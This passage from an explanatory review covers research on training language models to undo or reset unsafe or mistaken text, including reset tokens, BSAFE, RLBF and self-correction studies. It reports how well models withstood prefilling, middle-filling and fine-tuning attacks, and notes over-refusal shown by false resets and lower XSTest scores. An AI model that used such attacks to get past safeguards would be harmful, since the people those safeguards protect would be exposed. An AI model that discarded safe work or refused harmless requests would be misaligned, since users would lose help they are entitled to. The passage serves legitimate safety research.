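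u(1 − d) + uds = u(1 − d + ds)

For Llama under sampling, assume that the first answers of the model with the reset token are as often unsafe as those of the ordinary model, so u = 0.144. The visible rate is 0.028, which gives

1 − d + ds = 0.028 / 0.144 ≈ 0.194, so d(1 − s) ≈ 0.806

On these assumptions, the model catches and safely replaces about four in five unsafe answers. That makes d 0.81 if every replacement is safe, or 0.90 if one in ten is unsafe.

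The formula also assumes that resetting a safe answer never produces an unsafe one. This assumption matters because Llama reset on half of the prompts. If it reset equally often under sampling, and every unsafe answer users saw were a replacement, s would be 0.028 / 0.499, or 5.6 per cent. The true value is probably lower, which fits the observation that replacements were almost always safe.

The value of u is less certain. Zhang and colleagues made resets rarer by subtracting a fixed amount from the reset token's logit during generation. Subtracting 20 cuts the odds of a reset to about two billionths of what they were, which must have left few resets. The share of unsafe answers roughly doubled. Under greedy search, that would put it near 3 per cent, still below the ordinary model's 5.2 per cent. The training therefore seems to have made the first answers safer too, perhaps because the preference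 pairs discourage the model from finishing an unsafe answer it has started. If u under sampling were 0.07 instead of 0.144, d(1 − s) would be only 0.6.

A persistent user can also ask the same question many times and keep the worst answer. After ten samples per prompt, the ordinary Llama model had produced at least one unsafe answer for 66 per cent of prompts, and the model with the reset token for 16 per cent. For Gemma, the figures were over 80 and 39 per cent. If all prompts were equally risky, an unsafe rate of 2.8 per cent per sample would produce at least one unsafe answer for 25 per cent of prompts after ten samples. The lower figure of 16 per cent suggests that the remaining unsafe answers are concentrated on certain prompts. Zhang and colleagues think these rates are still far from what users would expect. The reset token also lowered the success rates of four deliberate attacks,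 by very different amounts.

### Delay and lost work

On the harmful prompts, users waited about one second longer on average for the first token that the program kept. Since the model reset on about half of these prompts, each reset probably added about two seconds. The number of useful tokens per second fell by about 12 per cent. Subtracting 5 from the reset token's logit removed most of this delay and slowdown and left safety about the same. On ordinary requests the model almost never reset, so there was virtually no effect on throughput.

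### A second test, with other judges and prompts

In *ERPO*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2025) retrained Llama-3-8B with the reset token to compare it with their own method, in which a model reasons about safety before it answers. They used a larger mix of training data, and a different classifier to judge the answers on the general safety tests. The table shows the share of answers that were harmful when no attack was used.

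| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning and DPO | With reset token |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 6.5% | 0.4% |
| StrongREJECT | 9.0% | 1.3% |
| HarmBench | 47.5% | 22.5% |
| SciKnowEval (misuse of chemicals) | 58.6% | 51.5% |
| SciSafeEval (toxic molecules and proteins) | 97.2% | 93.8% |

Zhang and colleagues' test also included AdvBench and StrongREJECT, so the improvement there does not depend on using Llama Guard 2 as the judge. But the reset token made little difference on the scientific questions. Many of these questions use technical notation for dangerous substances, and a model that does not recognise a nerve agent from its chemical formula has nothing to trigger a reset. The backspace models were similarly limited when mistakes looked plausible.

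Preference tuning also helped less consistently than in the original experiments. It reduced the reset model's rate of harmful answers from 3.8 to 0.4 per cent on AdvBench but raised it from 17.5 to 22.5 per cent on HarmBench.

### False resets

The high reset rates imply that models often discard safe text. If Llama's first answers were no more harmful than the ordinary model's, at most 5.2 of every 49.9 resets replaced an answer that would have been unsafe, so at least about 90 per cent of resets were unnecessary. The same calculation gives about 82 per cent for Gemma. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge such false positives but do not report how the discarded answers would have ended.

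Their printed examples show that the model's resets only loosely matched whether its text was harmful. In one, the model refused a request, reset and refused again in different words. In another, which the researchers describe as a correct reset, the user had asked for a tutorial on fake news, and the discarded text only suggested that the user write it. Asked for a manifesto calling for violence, the model wrote "Sure," and reset at once. That word is harmless by itself, but after such a request a harmful answer is likely to follow it. The model also missed obvious harm. When a prompt asked for a message threatening an actor's career unless she gave in to sexual demands, the model wrote the threats without resetting.

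A false reset on a harmful request only wastes time, because the user should get a refusal anyway. The greater risk is with harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. XSTest measures how well models handle these requests, and Feng and colleagues used it to test the chat version of Llama-3-8B after further training. The scores below are out of 100, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

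| Further training | MT-Bench | GSM8K | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 81.5 | 88.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.7 | 68.6 | 90.5 |
| DPO | 83.4 | 81.4 | 90.0 |
| Reset token | 71.8 | 74.9 | 82.0 |

Some of the lost helpfulness probably comes from the fine-tuning data, since ordinary fine-tuning also lowered the first two scores. The XSTest score dropped only with the reset token. False resets are a likely cause, but Feng and colleagues give no reset rates for these prompts that would confirm it. The chat version also started out more helpful than Zhang and colleagues' base models, so its helpfulness had further to fall.

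Penalizing unnecessary resets directly might help. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) deduct half a point whenever their model undoes text that contained no violation, and award a full point for a successful correction. They also object to discarding the whole answer when only a small part is bad, such as one offensive comment after pages of correct code.

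## Can a model remove only the unsafe part of an answer?

How much work a reset wastes depends on how much good text it discards. A model that resets after writing "Sure," in reply to a dangerous request loses one word. If it has written 800 useful tokens about problems in schools and then 50 tokens insulting a religious group, a reset discards all 850 and the model has to write the answer again, while a partial undo removes only the 50 insulting tokens.

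Starting again also gives the model another chance to produce a violation. Suppose each sentence has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a violation, and the model detects every violation at the end of the sentence. To produce 50 clean sentences, a model that starts again each time has to write about 65 on average, while one that replaces only the bad sentence writes about 51. For 200 clean sentences, the averages are about 646 and 202.

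Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) add in *BSAFE* that models can write biased or offensive sentences even when the user means no harm. Someone who asks about schools, for example, should still get an answer, so the model shouldn't replace those sentences with a refusal.

### Two ways to mark the faulty passage

In BSAFE, a model that detects a violation produces a backtrack marker, repeats the faulty passage word for word, produces a replace marker and writes a safe version. Sel and colleagues presented a later design, Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback (RLBF), at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. In RLBF, the model produces one token for the category of violation and another for the number of tokens to delete, then continues writing.

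The table adapts an example from the BSAFE training prompts, in which a sentence counts as mildly sexist because it assumes that leaders are men. Each word or full stop is one token.

| Stage | BSAFE | RLBF |
|---|---|---|
| Answer so far | A good leader communicates clearly. He is smart and confident. | A good leader communicates clearly. He is smart and confident. |
| Flag | Backtrack marker for bias | Category token for toxic content |
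| Passage to remove | Repeats "He is smart and confident.", then a replace marker | Command to delete the last 6 tokens |
| New text | They are smart and confident. | They are smart and confident. |
| Tokens spent on removal | 8 | 2 |
| Corrected answer | A good leader communicates clearly. They are smart and confident. | A good leader communicates clearly. They are smart and confident. |

For a longer example, take a finished answer of 1,000 tokens in which the model wrote a 50-token violation after the first 800 and replaced it with 50 safe tokens. The total number of tokens it has to generate is:

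| Undo action | Tokens generated |
|---|---|
| Reset | 1,851 |
| BSAFE | 1,102 |
| Single backspaces | 1,100 |
| RLBF | 1,052 |

Most of the saving comes from keeping the good text. RLBF saves another 50 tokens over BSAFE because it doesn't repeat the violation.

The shorter command requires the model to get a number right. If it is off by one, it leaves a stray word behind or deletes a good one. *AutoIndexer* (2026) tested whether a model trained to make edits could locate garbage tokens planted in text such as program code. The model found both the start and the end of the passage to delete in 69 per cent of cases. In one failure, it placed its cursor one token too late. RLBF has an easier task because the deleted passage always runs to the end of the text, so the model only has to find the start. But if the model notices a violation late, it also has to delete any good text written since.

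When the request itself is harmful, the answer may contain nothing worth keeping. In an illustration of BSAFE, the model starts a reply about bomb-making with "Sure," then flags the reply as dangerous and refuses, much as a model with a reset token would.

### A token for each policy

Both designs have separate tokens for different kinds of violation, so an operator can adjust each policy without retraining the model. Lowering the logit of the token for medical advice, for example, makes the model less likely to retract such advice. Sel and colleagues suggest that a researcher studying a model's medical knowledge might want this. Users must not be able to control these tokens, so the experiments assume attackers can't type them or change their logits.

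Backtracking tokens can also protect a model during later fine-tuning, which may otherwise weaken its safety training. The BSAFE paper proposes calculating the total probability the original model gives these tokens at each position in the new training text. If the total exceeds 0.01, training preserves the tokens' original probabilities and ignores the new text at that position. Training proceeds as usual at all other positions.

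To test this, the researchers fine-tuned a BSAFE model with 9 billion parameters on 100 harmful examples, going through them 25 times. They compared their method with one that protects only the first few tokens of an answer. They then gave the models requests from HEx-PHI, each followed by the opening of a harmful answer. The attack success rate was 7.7 per cent with their method and 80.3 per cent with the other. This protection would be useful to a company that fine-tunes models on customers' data, but it can't stop someone who has the model's parameters and trains it in the ordinary way.

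### Building examples from good answers

For BSAFE, the researchers used Google's Gemma 2 27B to write 128,000 question-and-answer pairs. They prompted it for answers that began normally and then included a given number of harmful sentences in a similar style, each followed by a corrected version. The violations could be minor or serious and come anywhere in the answer. The researchers also mixed in ordinary instructions and mathematics problems.

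After this training, the BSAFE versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B scored within half a percentage point of the ordinary instruction-tuned models on two mathematics benchmarks. But the quality of chat answers fell seriously. In the RLBF paper, Sel and colleagues trained a model on BSAFE-style data and compared its chat answers with an ordinary model's. Gemini 2.0, acting as judge, preferred the BSAFE model's answers in only 28.2 per cent of cases. The researchers attribute this to generic, low-quality training examples.

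Their replacement, BSAFE+, starts with good answers instead. First, the model they intend to train answers questions from chat datasets. The researchers then cut each answer at a random point and ask a language model to continue it with a subtle violation, such as medical misinformation or hate speech. They instruct this language model not to use giveaway phrases such as "let's be honest" and to introduce the harmful content as soon as possible, probably in the next sentence.

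Because the original answer was complete and safe, the researchers know where the deletion should start and how the answer should continue. The continuation is also in the model's own style, so fine-tuning doesn't teach the model to write like another model. The model trained on BSAFE+ data won 49.4 per cent of comparisons with the ordinary model.

The definition of a violation is broad. One BSAFE+ prompt applies both the toxic and hate speech labels to a sentence that calls a good leader "he". A reduction in violations may therefore include many mild cases as well as dangerous ones.

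### A formula without the violation

As printed, the RLBF fine-tuning formula contains an apparent mistake. For a prompt p and a safe answer split into a first part a and a second part b, it gives the loss

L = −log P(category, delete X, b | p, a)

The inserted violation v is missing from the model's input. Training on this input as written would teach the model to issue a delete command right after good text. In the example above, the input would end with "A good leader communicates clearly." and a command to delete six tokens would erase that sentence.

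The intended loss is almost certainly

L = −log P(category, delete X, b | p, a, v)

The paper bases X on the length of the violation, and at generation time the program deletes the X tokens before the command. Both steps make sense only if the violation is immediately before the command. The paper also calls its training data "masked", a term it uses for methods, such as training with the reset token, that keep harmful text in the input but leave it out of the loss.

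The BSAFE formula has the same omission, but its meaning is clear because Sel and colleagues also show the layout of a training example, with the harmful passage before the backtrack marker. The BSAFE loss does train the model to write harmful text in one place, the copy after the marker, and RLBF avoids this.

### What the rewards encourage

After fine-tuning, RLBF trains the model by reinforcement learning on answers that it generates itself. A second language model, the critic, reads each answer and marks any violations. The reward depends on the whole answer:

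| What the model did | What the critic found | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Kept all its text | No violation | +1 |
| Kept all its text | A violation anywhere | −1 |
| Deleted text | No violation in the deleted text | −0.5 |
| Deleted a violation | The corrected answer is safe, coherent and useful | +1 |
| Deleted a violation | The corrected answer is unsafe, incoherent or not useful | −0.2 |

The first two rewards encourage the model to leave safe answers alone and not to leave violations in place. The penalty of 0.5 discourages habitual deletion, but it is smaller than the penalty for leaving a violation in place. The penalty for a failed correction is only 0.2, which encourages the model to attempt corrections even before it has learned to write good replacements. Requiring corrected answers to be useful discourages the model from deleting a bad sentence and then refusing to help.

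These values imply how sure a model should be before it deletes something. Let q be the chance that a passage is a violation and c the chance that a correction would succeed, and assume that the rest of the answer is safe. The expected rewards are

keep the passage: 1 − 2q

delete it: −0.5(1 − q) + q[c − 0.2(1 − c)]

Deleting increases the expected reward when q is above 0.43 if corrections always succeed, 0.52 if they succeed half the time, and 0.65 if they never succeed. A model that followed these rewards closely would delete safe text much less often than Zhang and colleagues' Llama model with the reset token.

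An answer that contains a violation and successfully corrects it also gets the same reward as one that was safe throughout, so the model has a reason to avoid violations only if its corrections sometimes fail. The paper suggests an extra penalty for reproducing violations from the fine-tuning data, which would partly fix this.

The second gap is that the reward does not depend on how much good text the model deletes. The critic checks whether the deleted text contained a violation, so a model could delete a whole answer because of one bad sentence, rewrite it well and still earn +1. To counter this, training combines the reinforcement-learning objective with the fine-tuning loss, which favours deletions of exactly the right length.

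The critic is instructed to make the smallest possible edits. It must also correct refusals of normal questions, so the model should gain little by refusing everything.

### Results on planted and ordinary violations

In the BSAFE experiments, models had to continue a partial answer that already included the start of a toxic passage. In a test of 100 such answers, instruction-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters continued unsafely 52 to 69 per cent of the time, and their BSAFE versions did so 6 to 9 per cent of the time. On HEx-PHI requests with harmful openings, the rates were 61 to 77 per cent for the original models and 5 to 6.3 per cent for the BSAFE versions.

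The researchers also tested a reset method with Gemma 2 9B on their 100 cases. It failed in 45 per cent of them, compared with 9 per cent for BSAFE. The comparison favours BSAFE because its training examples had the same form as the test. It is also unclear which reset method they used, because at one point the paper credits it to Qi and colleagues, whose models refuse in words without deleting anything.

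The RLBF experiments used five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and questions from LMSYS, a collection of conversations with chatbots. One test used harmful questions. In another, called middle filling, an attacker inserted harmful text partway through an answer. The table gives the range of attack success rates across the five models.

| Training | Harmful questions | Middle filling |
|---|---|---|
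| Instruction tuning | 24–28% | 68–81% |
| Reinforcement learning without undo | 22–25% | 61–72% |
| BSAFE+ fine-tuning | 14–17% | 3–6% |
| RLBF | 1–2% | 3–7% |

Fine-tuning on BSAFE+ data alone stopped most of the middle-filling attacks, which closely resemble the examples in that data, and reinforcement learning brought no clear further gain. Reinforcement learning made a large difference on harmful questions, where the models wrote the violations themselves. Sel and colleagues also break down the middle-filling results for three of the models by ten categories of harm. RLBF prevented 92 to 98 per cent of attacks in every category, with the lowest rates for sexually explicit content and illicit drugs.

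Reinforcement learning without an undo action lowered the success rate on harmful questions by only 2 to 4 percentage points. That is surprisingly little for training that directly rewards safe answers, so this baseline may be weak. The paper also has no error bars, because training several versions of every model would have taken too much computation. Differences of one or two points in the table may therefore be noise, but the drop from about 15 to about 1.5 per cent is probably not.

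RLBF also did well against two kinds of attack that did not insert text into the answer. On four standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, the RLBF versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B scored within 0.3 percentage points of the original models. Given the BSAFE results, the near-even chat comparison for BSAFE+ is at least as reassuring as these scores, although it tested the model before reinforcement learning.

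### How much of the gain comes from deleting?

Sel and colleagues also prevented a trained RLBF model from producing the tokens that signal an undo. The figures match those of the smallest model, Llama 3 with 1 billion parameters.

| Model | Attack success on harmful questions |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 24% |
| RLBF, no undo allowed | 18% |
| RLBF, no undo in the middle of an answer | 7% |
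| RLBF | 1% |

This kind of test would have shown how much the backspace contributed to SequenceMatch. Without the undo action, RLBF loses 17 of the 23 points it gained over ordinary instruction tuning. It keeps the other 6 because training also made the model's first attempts somewhat safer. If those first attempts are equally unsafe with and without the undo action, the model catches and safely replaces about 94 per cent of its violations. They may not be exactly equal, since blocking a token the model has learned to rely on could make its answers worse.

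Of those 17 points, 6 depend on undoing text in the middle of an answer. The other 11 remain when the model can undo text only outside the middle, presumably near the beginning, where a reset would lose little. Partial undo therefore seems to matter less for harmful questions than for long answers that are mostly good but go wrong late.

### Deleting text that a reader may have seen

In RLBF, deletion changes only the text that the user receives. A separate program removes the last X tokens from that text and adds whatever the model writes next. The model's key-value cache is not rolled back, so the violation stays in its context, as a discarded answer does after a reset.

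Leaving the cache alone makes RLBF easier to run. It should also let RLBF work with hybrid models, whose fixed-size summaries are difficult to rewind. But the deleted text can still influence what follows. For example, the model might refer back to a sentence that the reader can't see. The reward partly discourages this because the critic judges whether the corrected answer is coherent.

Chatbots usually show text as the model generates it, so a user may read a violation before the program erases it. Sel and colleagues therefore propose a small buffer that holds back the newest tokens. Suppose a model generates 50 tokens per second and the buffer holds 100. The user sees everything two seconds late, and a 60-token violation stays hidden if the model deletes it immediately. If the violation is 150 tokens long, the first 50 have already reached the user by the time the model deletes it.

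The two papers come from researchers at Google and Virginia Tech, and neither claims that a deployed model uses these tokens. The safeguards that companies describe for streamed text rely on separate filters. Anthropic's developer documentation, for example, describes classifiers that monitor the output of Claude models from Claude 4 onwards. If the classifiers detect a violation, the stream ends with a refusal signal, and the developer must reset the conversation's context before continuing.

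Amazon's Bedrock service, which gives developers access to language models, buffers text by default and scans each chunk before sending it, which adds some delay, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026). Microsoft (2023) described a mode for its Azure OpenAI service in which the filter instead checks text while it is being sent to the user. Microsoft warned that some harmful text might reach users before the filter reacted, and offered the mode only to approved customers.

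## Does practice on planted mistakes carry over to a model's own mistakes?

Most training for undo actions uses mistakes planted in the text, such as random tokens or inserted violations. In use, a model has to notice its own mistakes, which seems to be harder. After fine-tuning alone, Zhang and colleagues' Llama model usually reset when the experimenters supplied a compliant opening, but almost never when it had written the text itself. The most direct tests of this gap use models that correct themselves in words, on tasks where a program can check every step. Like an undo action, a verbal correction requires the model to notice the mistake and find a better continuation.

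### Multiplication and Sudoku with planted errors

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), Wu, Kapur and colleagues applied a method from self-driving cars to written reasoning, hoping to avoid the cost of reinforcement learning. The developers of one driving model had made it less likely to drift out of its lane by randomly shifting the camera position during training and teaching the model to steer back.

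They used Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion each. The tasks were multiplying two four-digit numbers and solving 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. For each model and task, they fine-tuned a control copy on correct worked solutions and an error-trained copy on a mixture of 80 per cent correct solutions and 20 per cent solutions with one to four planted errors.

In one of their examples, the correct step adds 9,872 and 86,380 to get 96,252. The altered solution gives 106,252, continues with "Ah! I made a mistake" and then states the correct sum. As with SequenceMatch, training does not reward the model for writing the planted mistake, but here the wrong sum stays in the text.

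To make the multiplication errors realistic, Wu and colleagues studied the errors of two fine-tuned models, Qwen and an older Gemma model that they left out of the main experiment. They then wrote a program that produces six kinds of error, including wrong carries, one or two wrong digits, and results that are off by up to 10 or 100. Half of the errors the program plants in additions are wrong carries.

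Wu and colleagues checked the program against 100 faulty solutions from each control copy. For each wrong step, they had the program generate 10,000 planted errors and looked for an exact match. They found one for 95 to 99 per cent of the wrong steps, depending on the model. For 70 per cent of Qwen's wrong steps, the program produced the exact step more than 15 per cent of the time. They report this check only for multiplication, so it is unclear how realistic the Sudoku errors were.

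### What the models recognised

The researchers tested the error-trained copies by cutting solutions off just after the first error and letting the copies continue. They counted an error as recognised if the next step was the admission, and as corrected if the step after that was right. The errors came either from the program or from the control copy.

| Model, task and measure | Planted errors | Control copy's errors |
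|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multiplication: recognised | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen, multiplication: corrected | 99% | 40% |
| Gemma, multiplication: recognised | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, Sudoku: recognised | 94% | 8% |

The errors in the last column came from the control copy, not the error-trained copy being tested. The two copies started from the same model and learned similar solutions, so they probably make similar errors. But the control copy must have made some errors that the error-trained copy would have avoided, and those are presumably easier to notice. The drop for a model's own mistakes may therefore be larger. On the other hand, the test counts a late recognition as a miss.

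Qwen often recognised an error without correcting it. Out of every 100 of the control copy's multiplication errors, it admitted 78 and corrected 40, so in 38 cases it admitted a mistake and then got the step wrong again. Wu and colleagues write that the model almost always repeated the original wrong step in such cases, but by their count exact repeats made up only 25 per cent of the cases that Qwen failed to correct. With 60 failures per 100 errors, that is about 15 repeats, compared with 38 unsuccessful admissions. Sampling at higher temperatures, which makes less likely steps more frequent, barely changed Qwen's results.

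Deleting the wrong step might not solve this, because a SequenceMatch model that always picks the most likely token would write the same error again.

The error-trained copies were only slightly more accurate than the controls, with gains below 5 percentage points on multiplication. Qwen had little room to improve because its control copy already solved 92 per cent of the problems. If each failure came from a single error, correcting 40 per cent of those errors would add about 3 points. Llama solved only 2 per cent, so it had plenty of room to improve, but it could not correct its errors.

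On Sudoku, Qwen and Llama gained roughly 10 points and Gemma gained nothing. Correction probably explains only part of Qwen's gain. If Qwen recognised 8 per cent of its errors and fixed all of those, correction would add less than 8 points. The planted errors may also have helped by making the training data more varied, as planted digits seem to have done in the SequenceMatch arithmetic experiments.

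### Was checking simply too hard?

Checking a sum takes about as much work as calculating it, so a model that cannot do the sum may be unable to check it either. Wu and colleagues added Sudoku to test this explanation. In a 4×4 puzzle, each row, column and 2×2 box must contain the numbers 1 to 4. Finding the next move requires a search, but checking that a number breaks no rule only requires looking at its row, column and box. For Qwen, recognition carried over far worse on Sudoku than on sums, the opposite of what we would expect if difficult checking were the main obstacle.

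The test is weaker than it looks because only half of the planted Sudoku errors broke a rule. The other half were moves that the puzzle did not yet force. Suppose a cell's row contains a 1, its column contains a 2, and nothing else restricts it. Writing 3 breaks no rule, but it counts as an error because 4 is still possible. To catch this error, the model has to work out every number the cell could hold, which is the same work as finding a valid move.

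Wu and colleagues found that planting only illegal moves in Sudoku did not teach the models to correct errors. This suggests that unforced moves were an important part of the models' own errors, but the paper does not report how well the models recognized each kind. The fact that some errors were easier to check was therefore not enough for the models to learn correction, though their typical errors may still have been hard to check.

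### Learning from mistakes during pretraining

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, got a much better result by planting mistakes from the start of training. They trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on program-generated school mathematics problems. A typical problem describes how many backpacks of various kinds a school has, with each quantity depending on others, and the solution calculates one quantity per sentence. All numbers wrap around after 22 to keep the arithmetic easy.

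The most common mistake in this task is to start calculating a quantity before the values it depends on are known. Ye and colleagues planted this mistake in solutions by starting a sentence with a quantity that cannot be calculated yet. They then added a special "back" token, which deletes nothing, followed by the correct sentence.

The table shows accuracy on problems that need 23 operations, while the training problems needed at most 15. One column is for models trained with the question after the description of the quantities, and the other is for models trained with the question before it.

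| Chance of a planted mistake at each step | Question last | Question first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7% | 78.3% |
| 5% | 83.9% | 78.8% |
| 10% | 90.6% | 81.7% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 88.3% |
| 50% | 93.6% | 94.5% |

All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so those with more planted mistakes covered fewer problems. The loss in these runs included the false starts, but the models did not learn to make many. With a planted-mistake rate of 20 per cent, they used the back token less than 0.3 times per problem. A correct start is more likely than any one false start, so a model that picks likely tokens usually starts correctly. Leaving the false starts out of the loss made little difference to accuracy.

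The planted mistakes did not have to be real ones. In another version, Ye and colleagues took a quantity from a later sentence and treated it as a false start, even though it might already have been calculable. At a 10 per cent rate, accuracy rose to 90.1 per cent with the question last and 88.3 per cent with the question first. At a 50 per cent rate, it fell to 61.1 and 54.7 per cent, well below the accuracy from training without mistakes. This version is easy to apply to existing solutions because nobody has to work out which steps are possible, but the rate has to be moderate.

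Ye and colleagues also tested error detection in models trained only on correct solutions. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state, to tell whether a quantity was ready to calculate. The probe was right 99 per cent of the time overall but detected only about 60 per cent of the model's false starts, so here too the model's own mistakes were harder to catch.

They then used the probe to control an undo action. Whenever the probe detected a mistake, the program removed the sentence and let the model try again, up to ten times per solution. This raised accuracy on the problems with the question last only from 78 to about 80 per cent. A perfect detector improved accuracy much more, so the probe's missed errors and false alarms limited the benefit of deleting sentences.

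### Why the two experiments disagree

| | Wu and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of training | Fine-tuning of finished models | Training from scratch |
| Parameters | 1 to 1.5 billion | About 0.1 billion |
| Tokens in that stage | At most 41 million | 39 to 52 billion |
| Main kind of mistake | Wrong calculation or Sudoku move | Wrong choice of what to calculate next |
| Planted mistakes per step | About 0.07 in multiplication | 0.05 to 1 in the rates shown above |
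| What they measured | Accuracy and recognition of individual errors | Accuracy and number of retries |

The stage and amount of training are more likely to explain the disagreement than model size, since the smaller models did better. Ye and colleagues took models that had learned only from correct solutions and fine-tuned them on data with a 20 per cent rate of planted mistakes. With LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small additions to them, accuracy on the 23-operation problems with the question last was 63 to 79 per cent, no real improvement on the original 78 per cent. When they updated all the parameters, accuracy reached 88 per cent.

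The successful fine-tuning used about 39 billion tokens, as many as the original training. Wu and colleagues used roughly a thousand times fewer, so their failure does not contradict this result. The amount of text does not fully explain the difference, though, because the LoRA runs on these problems also used about 39 billion tokens without the same success. Ye and colleagues suggest that correcting an error requires large changes to a model's internal calculations.

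Wu and colleagues also planted few mistakes. Their altered multiplication solutions averaged 2.5 errors, but only a fifth of the solutions were altered, so the average over all solutions was 0.5. With seven steps per solution, as in their example, that is an error rate of about 7 per cent per step, close to Ye and colleagues' 5 per cent. At that 5 per cent rate, Ye and colleagues' models gained 6 points in one version of the task and less than 1 in the other, about as little as Wu and colleagues' models gained on multiplication.

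Whether practice carries over probably also depends on the kind of mistake. A model that rejects one quantity can choose another from the problem. Ye and colleagues suggest that naming a quantity also makes it easier to check, because the model then attends to that quantity instead of comparing all of them. A sum has only one correct result, and a model that recalculates it with the same parameters may get the same wrong one. Sudoku involves choosing between moves, and Wu and colleagues saw larger gains on it, though not for Gemma.

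The two papers also measured different things. Ye and colleagues do not report what share of its own mistakes each model corrected after training with planted ones. The models may have become more accurate partly because they learned which quantities were ready to be calculated, and so made fewer mistakes in the first place. The result is good evidence that training with planted mistakes can improve reasoning, but weaker evidence that practice in correcting them carries over to a model's own mistakes.

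### Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compared practice on a fixed set of mistakes with practice on a model's own, using two early versions of Google's Gemini. The model answers a question, is told that there might be an error, and answers again. The instruction is the same whether or not the first answer was right.

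The researchers first tried supervised fine-tuning on pairs of a wrong answer from the original model and a correct answer. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's first answers, but worse at correcting the first answers it now wrote itself.

The researchers' coding experiment shows the same gap. In the repair test, the model has to fix faulty programs from PaLM 2, an older Google model. SCoRe is their reinforcement-learning method.

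| Training | Repair of PaLM 2's programs | Own first attempt | Own second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| Supervised pairs | 59.8% | 56.1% | 54.3% |
| SCoRe | 60.6% | 52.4% | 64.6% |

Models trained with supervised learning and with SCoRe were about equally good at repairing another model's programs. When they revised their own programs, the supervised model's second attempts were slightly worse than its first, while the SCoRe model's were 12.2 points better. A test that used only prepared mistakes would not have shown this difference.

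Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts was not enough by itself, though. In an ordinary version, the model learned to give its best answer first and then leave it alone. That earns as much reward on the training problems as learning to correct. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained SCoRe in two stages:

1. Training rewards a correct second answer, while a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The model cannot simply move all the improvement into its first answer.
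2. Training rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the bonus is α(r₂ − r₁), with α ideally above 1. Repairing a wrong answer earns α, spoiling a correct one costs α, and all other cases earn no bonus.

On mathematics, the original model's second answers were 11.2 points less accurate than its first answers. After SCoRe training, they were 4.4 points more accurate. Most of this 15.6-point change came from the model changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. The share of problems where this happened fell by 14.4 points, while the share where it corrected a wrong answer rose by only 1.2 points. On code, corrections contributed more. The original model fixed about 17 per cent of its wrong programs, and the SCoRe model fixed about 32 per cent.

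SCoRe differs from the supervised method in how the model learns as well as in the source of the mistakes, and how the model learns from its own attempts also matters. When the researchers replaced reinforcement learning in the second stage with supervised fine-tuning on the model's own successful corrections, the gain from the first to the second answer fell from 4.4 to 2.2 points.

A model also needs some ability to solve the task. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models with weak reasoning in Korean. The test used 200 mathematics problems that the models had initially got wrong, together with their wrong solutions. The models did not learn to correct themselves in Korean, and their Korean reasoning improved little.

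### Diffusion models that practise on their own drafts

When a diffusion language model fills in several blanks in the same round, it picks each new token independently of the others, so two sensible guesses may not fit together. These models therefore routinely have to repair their own guesses.

*Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models* (Yao, 2026) uses LLaDA2.1-mini, the 16-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues extended. The model was originally trained to restore correct tokens that had been replaced with random ones, such as "capital" with "banana". But when it generates text, it has to edit its own plausible guesses.

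Yao's method hides 30 to 80 per cent of a document's tokens and lets the current model fill in some of the gaps. The model then learns to replace its wrong guesses with the original tokens and keep its correct ones. A small share of the errors in the training data are still random. Yao trained a LoRA adapter on 50,000 English educational documents and left the generation procedure unchanged.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Edits per answer before | Edits per answer after |
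|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 43.7% | 44.6% | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 82.4% | 84.0% | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| CMATH (Chinese school mathematics) | 82.3% | 87.8% | 11.9 | 7.5 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 30.0% | 30.0% | 130.2 | 86.0 |

The model made fewer edits on every test, so here, too, practice on its own errors made it somewhat more cautious about editing. Most of the improvement on CMATH came from problems where the original model had miscopied its final answer. In one case, it correctly calculated a distance of 1,440 km and then gave the answer as 4,440. The new training did not help with competition problems, perhaps because the model lacks the reasoning they require, but a test of 30 problems could easily miss a small effect.

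Yao did not train a comparison model on the same documents with random errors, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. The CMATH answers also became about 55 per cent longer, which may have helped the model calculate. Yao presents the work as a first study and lists training the comparison model as a next step.

Wang and colleagues also trained their editing model on its own earlier predictions, mixed with correct tokens because predictions alone were too unreliable early in training. The comparison model lacked both this training and the new insertion and deletion actions, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. *Let It Go or Learn to Self-Correct* (2026) uses similar training for grid puzzles. A diffusion model learns to recover the correct grid from noisy versions of its own predictions, which may be partly wrong.

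### Do the planted errors differ from the real ones?

One explanation for the gap is that models learn to correct only the kinds of error they saw in training. Reviser's deletions and the supervised Gemini models followed this pattern. The RLBF results also fit, since fine-tuning on inserted violations worked much better against inserted text than against violations the models wrote themselves.

Wu and colleagues favour this explanation, but their check showed that their program could produce nearly all of the models' multiplication errors, often with high probability. Any remaining mismatch must be mainly in where the errors occur. The program plants them at random steps, whereas a model makes them at steps that are difficult for it.

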